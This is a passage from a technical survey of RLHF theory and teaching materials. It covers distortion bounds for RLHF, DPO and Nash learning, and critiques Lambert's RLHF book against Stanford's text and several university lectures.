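Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average utility a method achieves. They call the worst case of this ratio the method's distortion. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, people get half the average utility they could have had.

In their model, described in the previous section, a larger η means that people choose the reply they prefer more reliably. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

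(η / 2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η))

At η = 5, someone choosing between replies worth 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5.

The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens at both ends, so a very strong preference adds little more to the win rate than a fairly strong one. If the probability of winning rose linearly with the difference in utility, a reply's average win rate would rise with its average utility, and the Borda winner would be the reply with the highest average utility.

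The table shows the bounds for large η with unlimited data. In this setup, DPO is equivalent to RLHF.

| Method | Free to move any distance from the reference policy | Limited distance |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| RLHF and DPO | At least about η, at most a multiple of η² | At least exponential in η |
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |

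When training limits how far the model can move from its starting point, RLHF's distortion can be unbounded if the two replies in a pair aren't drawn independently. The sizes of the fitted utilities then matter as well as their order, because training trades off gains in utility against distance from the starting point.

These are worst cases, so they don't predict how much utility a typical chatbot loses. They do show that a stronger guarantee than RLHF's is possible with the same data. Gölz and colleagues extend the warning to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, which combine votes from people with different tastes and tasks into one Bradley–Terry ranking.

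### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues published in 2024, keeps the pairwise win rates instead of reducing them to one score per reply. It treats training as a game between two policies, both limited in how far they may move from the reference policy. Each is trained to write replies that people prefer to the other's. At equilibrium, no permitted policy can beat the trained one more than half the time. Without the limit, the result is the von Neumann winner from the section on dueling bandits. In the five-voter example, that means always writing A, which beats both rivals.

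This method gives a better worst-case guarantee, but not always a better result. In case 1 of the utilities table, it picks A and gets an average of 0.60, while the Borda winner gets 0.14. In case 2 it still picks A, although B would have given people 0.94. Also, without a limit on distance, a 51% majority for one of two replies is enough to make the model write that reply every time.

Nash learning makes training more complicated too, because the policy has to improve against an opponent that is itself improving, whereas RLHF optimizes a fixed reward. Developers also lose the single score for each reply. A reward model can compare 16 replies with 16 scores, but comparing every pair takes 120 predictions.

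Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that Nash learning's guarantee covers the whole population but not the groups within it, so a good average can hide a group that fares badly. Their method gives different groups different mixes of replies and matches the best possible worst-case bound for every group at once, even when the groups overlap. It needs only one comparison per person, and the amount of data required grows slowly with the number of groups. Small groups still require a large overall sample, so that it includes enough of their members.

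A test of the new method used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-off group, the best single mix of coffees would have given 28% more average utility than Nash learning, but only 8% more than the new method. The developer has to define the groups in advance and know which ones each user belongs to, during both training and use.

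## What practitioner guides cover and leave out

Lambert's book is the main guide to RLHF for people who train models. One chapter addresses the difficult question of what a preference is, and a lecture in the accompanying series covers Arrow's theorem. The book has less on what the Bradley–Terry model assumes and which comparisons to collect, but it has a great deal on getting a model to train, which the Stanford book covers only briefly.

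### A website that became a book

Lambert bought the web address in May 2024 and drafted the first chapters that August. He added chapters on reward models and preferences by the end of the year. He added one on DPO in March 2025 and finished a first version in April. The lecture videos came in March 2026, a month before the final edits for print.

In Interconnects' *5 useful things you'll learn in my new post-training textbook (shipping now!)*, Nathan Lambert says he wanted to document methods he could not find explained online, such as rejection sampling, which means generating several replies and training on the best. In the preface to Manning's print edition, he recalls his shock at how little was public, with "even basic definitions for common training algorithms" missing.

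The chapters follow the order in which a developer would need them. The first three are introductory, the next six cover training methods, then four cover data and preferences, and four more cover practical problems such as evaluation. Readers learn to fit a reward model in chapter 5 but don't consider what a preference is until chapter 10, whereas the Stanford book starts with models of choice. In the November 2026 version, the chapter on reinforcement learning algorithms takes up 45 of about 208 pages of main text, and the chapter on the nature of preferences takes up six.

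The publisher of Kulkarni's guide likewise promises the principles of RLHF and practice in applying them to language models.

### Bradley–Terry without its assumptions

Lambert gives each reply a positive strength, and the probability that one reply beats another is its share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as e^r turns this into the logistic formula. He then derives the loss for training a reward model and shows that two versions of it in well-known papers are equivalent. He calls the model "a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well".

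Lambert assumes that the strengths exist, whereas Luce derives them from an independence condition. Lambert's chapters on reward models, DPO and preference data don't state this condition, so readers don't see what they are taking for granted. The chapters do cover the Plackett–Luce loss for rankings of several replies, where the condition matters more than it does for pairs. Lambert comes closest to the issue at the end of the chapter on preferences, where he remarks that offering people more than two options may change the results. Without the condition, a reader can't tell which changes would be a problem for the model.

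The reward model chapter also incorrectly describes the model's output as the probability that a text is "of high quality". Only the difference between two scores gives a probability, as Lambert explains a few paragraphs later.

Lambert's DPO chapter is more thorough than the university lectures. He derives the best possible policy under the KL penalty line by line, then the DPO loss and its gradient. But his formula for IPO is wrong. It uses the log-odds that people prefer a reply, as RLHF and DPO do, while IPO uses the probability itself.

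He also writes that β sets the KL divergence in DPO, but it only sets how strongly DPO penalizes moving away from the reference policy. How far the model moves also depends on the data. For example, if two replies start out equally likely, β is 0.5, and 73% of readers prefer the first reply, the ideal policy has a KL divergence of 0.33 from the reference policy. If 95% prefer it, the divergence is 0.67.

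### Buying comparisons

Lambert's chapter on preference data is probably the best public account of how developers buy it. In his example, a contract worth about $500,000 runs for six weeks, with weekly batches. The developer and the supplier use the early batches to settle the instructions, and throw much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, the developer hopes to see the model improve. Lambert warns that some suppliers have delivered what they promised only after legal or financial threats, and that the small print often forbids releasing the data.

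He also covers how to ask people for their preferences, including whether to allow ties, how many points to put on the scale, and whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the replies. A judge who wrote the prompt may favour replies that flatter them.

His main advice on what to compare is to use replies from the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models write differently. He doesn't give a rule for choosing which pair to send to annotators next, such as the one based on Fisher information in the Stanford book.

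Weekly batches would suit such a rule well because the developer could refit the reward model after each delivery and use it to choose the next week's pairs. If the typical pair splits readers 73 to 27, evenly split pairs would give the same precision with about 21% fewer comparisons (see the section on elicitation). That would save roughly $100,000 on a $500,000 contract, if the price rises in line with the number of comparisons and annotators judge close pairs just as carefully. Either assumption could fail, and the developer would also have to build the selection system. Leaving the method out is defensible, but a page on how to test it in the second week would have been useful.

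Some developers now do almost the opposite of what the theory recommends. Lambert describes an approach called Delta Learning, in which the contrast between the two replies matters more than which models wrote them. The teams behind the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 independently took every preferred reply from a language model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected reply from one with 0.6 billion. Most readers could easily pick the better reply in such pairs, so the pairs would have almost no Fisher information.

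Fisher information helps choose what to ask annotators, whereas Delta Learning uses no annotators because its developers assume that the larger model's reply is better. They want examples that push their model in a useful direction. DPO starts by giving every pair the same weight, however obvious the answer, and reduces the weight only as the model learns to tell the two replies apart. The drawback of Delta Learning is that all the labels agree, and in that case β fails to restrain DPO's ideal policy.

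Lambert's advice on rankings would also help readers of the Stanford book. If a developer splits rankings into pairs and shuffles them into the dataset, a prompt with nine ranked replies counts six times as much as a prompt with four. The reward model also overfits, because comparisons from the same prompt are closely related. OpenAI's InstructGPT team kept each prompt's comparisons together and averaged them, so every prompt had equal weight.

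He also describes an attempt to use strength of preference, which most developers discard. For Llama 2, Meta subtracted a margin from the difference between the two replies' scores before calculating the loss. Suppose a labeller rates one reply 5 and the other 2, for a margin of 3, and the reward model already scores them 3 apart. The ordinary loss is then only 0.05, so training barely changes the scores. With the margin, the loss is 0.69, and training keeps pushing the scores apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because it helped less as training grew. That is some evidence against using strength of preference, though it covers only one method.

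### Lambert on the nature of preferences

In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert traces RLHF to three sources: the study of human preferences in philosophy, psychology and economics; optimal control and reinforcement learning; and deep learning. The history starts with the *Port-Royal Logic* of 1662, which advised weighing good and bad outcomes by their probability, and continues with Jeremy Bentham's attempt to measure pleasure and pain on one scale and Frank Ramsey's 1931 work on belief and preference. Lambert also reports that some economists think preferences can't be measured, partly because people have preferences about their own preferences. For example, someone may want crisps but wish they didn't.

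Lambert's central argument is that engineers treat costs, rewards and preferences as the same thing, although they differ. Costs come from control theory, and engineers can usually measure them, as with the energy a machine uses. Rewards come from the psychology of animal learning. Preferences belong to people and change with time, context and the way the options are presented. Reinforcement learning's guarantees assume a fixed reward, so Lambert concludes that RLHF uses the same algorithms without those guarantees.

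Developers normally freeze the reward model before the reinforcement learning step, so the algorithm has a fixed target. But they have no guarantee that the target matches what people want.

The RLHF Book lecture on preferences goes further into theorems, relying on a 1947 result by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about choices between gambles. If a person's preferences satisfy four axioms (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the person chooses as if maximising the average of some utility. Independence means that someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C. This differs from both Luce's and Arrow's conditions, so a student who reads widely will meet three conditions with almost the same name.

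Lambert presents this theorem as the justification for giving each reply a single reward. He then argues that its axioms mostly fail in RLHF because preferences change while people label, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that a reward model reduces to one number. The last objection is weak, because a single utility can combine many qualities, as a factor model does.

The justification has a bigger gap, which would remain even if every axiom held. Von Neumann and Morgenstern derive utility from choices between gambles, which annotators never see. Suppose a reward model scores three medical replies 2, 1 and 0, and the last contains dangerous advice. RLHF maximises the average reward, so, apart from the KL penalty, it treats a coin toss between the best and worst replies as equal to the middle reply for certain. A perfectly consistent person could produce the same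 comparisons and still prefer the middle reply to the coin toss.

Lambert covers Arrow's theorem in one line of the lecture, summarising it as the impossibility of a voting rule that meets a few basic fairness criteria. He doesn't list the criteria or mention that the theorem needs at least three options, so a student couldn't work out why it doesn't apply to majority voting between two replies. In the written chapter, he does mention the most promising way around such theorems, which is to assume that utilities are comparable between people. He doesn't cover strategic voting or the result that pooled comparisons rank replies by Borda score.

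The lecture also refers students to the position paper on social choice by Conitzer and colleagues, which Lambert co-wrote. The paper discusses whose preferences should count and how to combine feedback from labellers who disagree. Lambert leaves these questions open, along with others he raises in the data chapter, such as how many people it takes to represent a population, whether professional labellers follow their instructions or their own values, and whether disagreement is noise or a signal.

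Lambert is too pessimistic in places. In the introduction to *The Nature of Preferences* in Manning's print edition, he promises to explain "Why RLHF will never be a fully solved problem". Arrow's theorem doesn't establish that, since a developer can reasonably give up one of its conditions. In the lecture, he also blames many of RLHF's biases on reducing preferences to rewards. But Nash learning, which has no reward model, would still pick up annotators' bias toward long replies from the same comparisons.

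### What the Stanford book treats lightly

The front page of Stanford's book marks its section on the foundations of reinforcement learning as optional. A reader who skips it can still follow the other chapters but would struggle to run RLHF.

The early history of DPO shows why practical knowledge matters. The method appeared in May 2023 with a complete derivation, but according to Lambert, no clearly influential model used it until that autumn. The breakthrough depended on finding a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how far each update moves the model and that can't be worked out from the derivation.

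Lambert's chapter on reinforcement learning gives many practical details. For example, PPO needs four models: the one being trained, a frozen copy of it, the reward model, and another that estimates how much reward to expect. DPO needs only the first two, and a developer can halve its peak memory use by running the frozen copy over the data in advance and saving the results.

Lambert (2026), in *Q&A 1*, compares two ways to average the loss over a batch, either within each reply first or over all tokens at once. Suppose a batch contains one reply of 10 tokens and another of 1,000. Under the first method, each reply has half the influence, so each token in the short reply counts 100 times as much as a token in the long one. Under the second, the long reply has 99% of the influence. The formula for RLHF's objective doesn't include this choice, but it affects how the model is trained.

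The guide also covers reward models that don't use comparisons, which developers use for mathematics and other reasoning tasks. An outcome reward model estimates, at every token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. A process reward model judges each step of the reasoning. People or programs label each solution separately, so these models don't involve a choice model. Where the answer can be checked, it also doesn't matter whose preferences count. The Stanford book's theory doesn't apply to these models.

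The code is small enough for one person to run. In *Q&A 2*, Lambert lists five exercises, including training a reward model, running DPO and improving a 1.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning. He suggests starting with DPO or instruction tuning because neither needs a separate reward model or new replies generated during training. The reward model exercise uses UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI model judged the replies, so a reader can finish it without seeing any human preferences.

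That exercise also has a weak test of success. Lambert tells readers to watch whether the gap between preferred and rejected replies grows, but it can grow because the model is memorising its training data. He invites readers to contribute a separate test of 50 to 200 examples to use while adjusting the settings. For a reward model that is right 70% of the time, the margin of error would be about 13 percentage points with 50 examples and 6 with 200. A test of that size is enough to catch a broken run, but not to choose between two similar settings.

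The chapter on evaluation has sections on why many outside comparisons are unreliable and on contamination, which happens when test questions leak into the training data. The reward model chapter lists benchmarks for chat, mathematics, images and agents. In the lecture, Lambert warns that a reward model's accuracy is a "proxy for a proxy", because a more accurate reward model doesn't always train a better language model. Stanford's chapter on learning covers cross-validation, which checks whether a model predicts choices by repeatedly testing it on data held back from training. This doesn't test whether a chatbot trained on that model is any good.

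### Four materials compared

The table compares what each work teaches about six things.

- Origin: the assumption about people that leads to Bradley–Terry.
- Luce's condition: whether the work covers it.
- Query selection: a method for choosing the next comparison. General advice on collecting data doesn't count.
- Aggregation theorems: whether the work names them, and whether it gives their conditions.
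- Implementation: the most practical material provided.
- Evaluation: the tests taught.

| Material | Origin | Luce's condition | Query selection | Aggregation theorems | Implementation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford book | Random utility | Central theme | Fisher information | Three, with conditions | Python examples | Cross-validation |
| Yang, CS224N lecture | None | No | No | No | Formulas | Held-out human judgments |
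| Brunskill, CS234 lecture | None | No | One slide, on robots | Points to social choice | Formulas | Held-out human judgments |
| Lambert's book and lectures | None | No | No | Arrow's, without conditions | Code for training language models | A full chapter and benchmarks |

### University or industry?

The table doesn't show a clear divide between universities and industry. On choice models, Yang's Stanford lecture is much closer to Lambert's guide than to the Stanford book. Lambert proves more about DPO and says more about Arrow than Yang does.

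People also move between the two settings. Lambert, for example, has taught a session of Stanford's dedicated course. He co-wrote the position paper on social choice, so he certainly knows the subject and must have had other reasons for giving it so little space.

A divide between whole courses and single lectures fits a little better, since only the Stanford book covers all of the first four columns. But Lambert's roughly 200 pages and 12-hour lecture series leave out Luce's condition and query selection, and Niekum's dedicated course at UMass Amherst had no session title on voting. A short lecture can also cover these problems. McGill's *COMP579, Lecture 24* (2024) moves from DPO to cyclic preferences and introduces Nash learning to handle them.

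The works differ most clearly in purpose. The Stanford book is mainly about measuring what people want, with RLHF as one use of the measurements. Lambert and Yang mainly teach people to improve a language model, with preferences as one kind of training signal. Four works are too few to establish a pattern.

### Why the materials differ

Lambert designed his lectures for students early in a master's or doctorate who have taken basic courses in machine learning and natural language processing. Stanford expects its students to know statistics, linear algebra and machine learning. Many students could use either course, so readers' backgrounds explain little of the difference in what they cover.

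They may want different things, though. The ten questions Lambert answered in his first Q&A session were mostly about data mixes, algorithms and code, and none was about choice models or disagreement. He chose the questions himself and hadn't yet given the lecture on preferences, so this is only weak evidence of what learners care about.

Length explains even less. Luce's condition takes one sentence to state, and the red and blue buses take another paragraph.

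Current practice is a more plausible reason for these omissions, although this is conjecture. Luce's condition causes most trouble when people choose among several options, but reward models usually learn from pairs. Choosing questions carefully matters most when answers are expensive, but many teams now use cheap AI judgments. Lambert recommends that most practitioners start with AI-generated comparisons and a method like DPO. Careful selection may become more important, though. In his Q&A, Lambert describes a shift in paid annotation from low-skilled work to experts in fields such as law, finance and healthcare. A lawyer's time costs far more than casual labelling, so a badly chosen comparison will waste more money.

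Authors probably also teach what they have worked on. The Stanford book's attention to elicitation and economics matches Koyejo's and Haupt's research. The first half of Lambert's lecture on preferences comes from a 2023 paper on the history of RLHF that he wrote with two colleagues. Without it, the guide might not have had a chapter on preferences.
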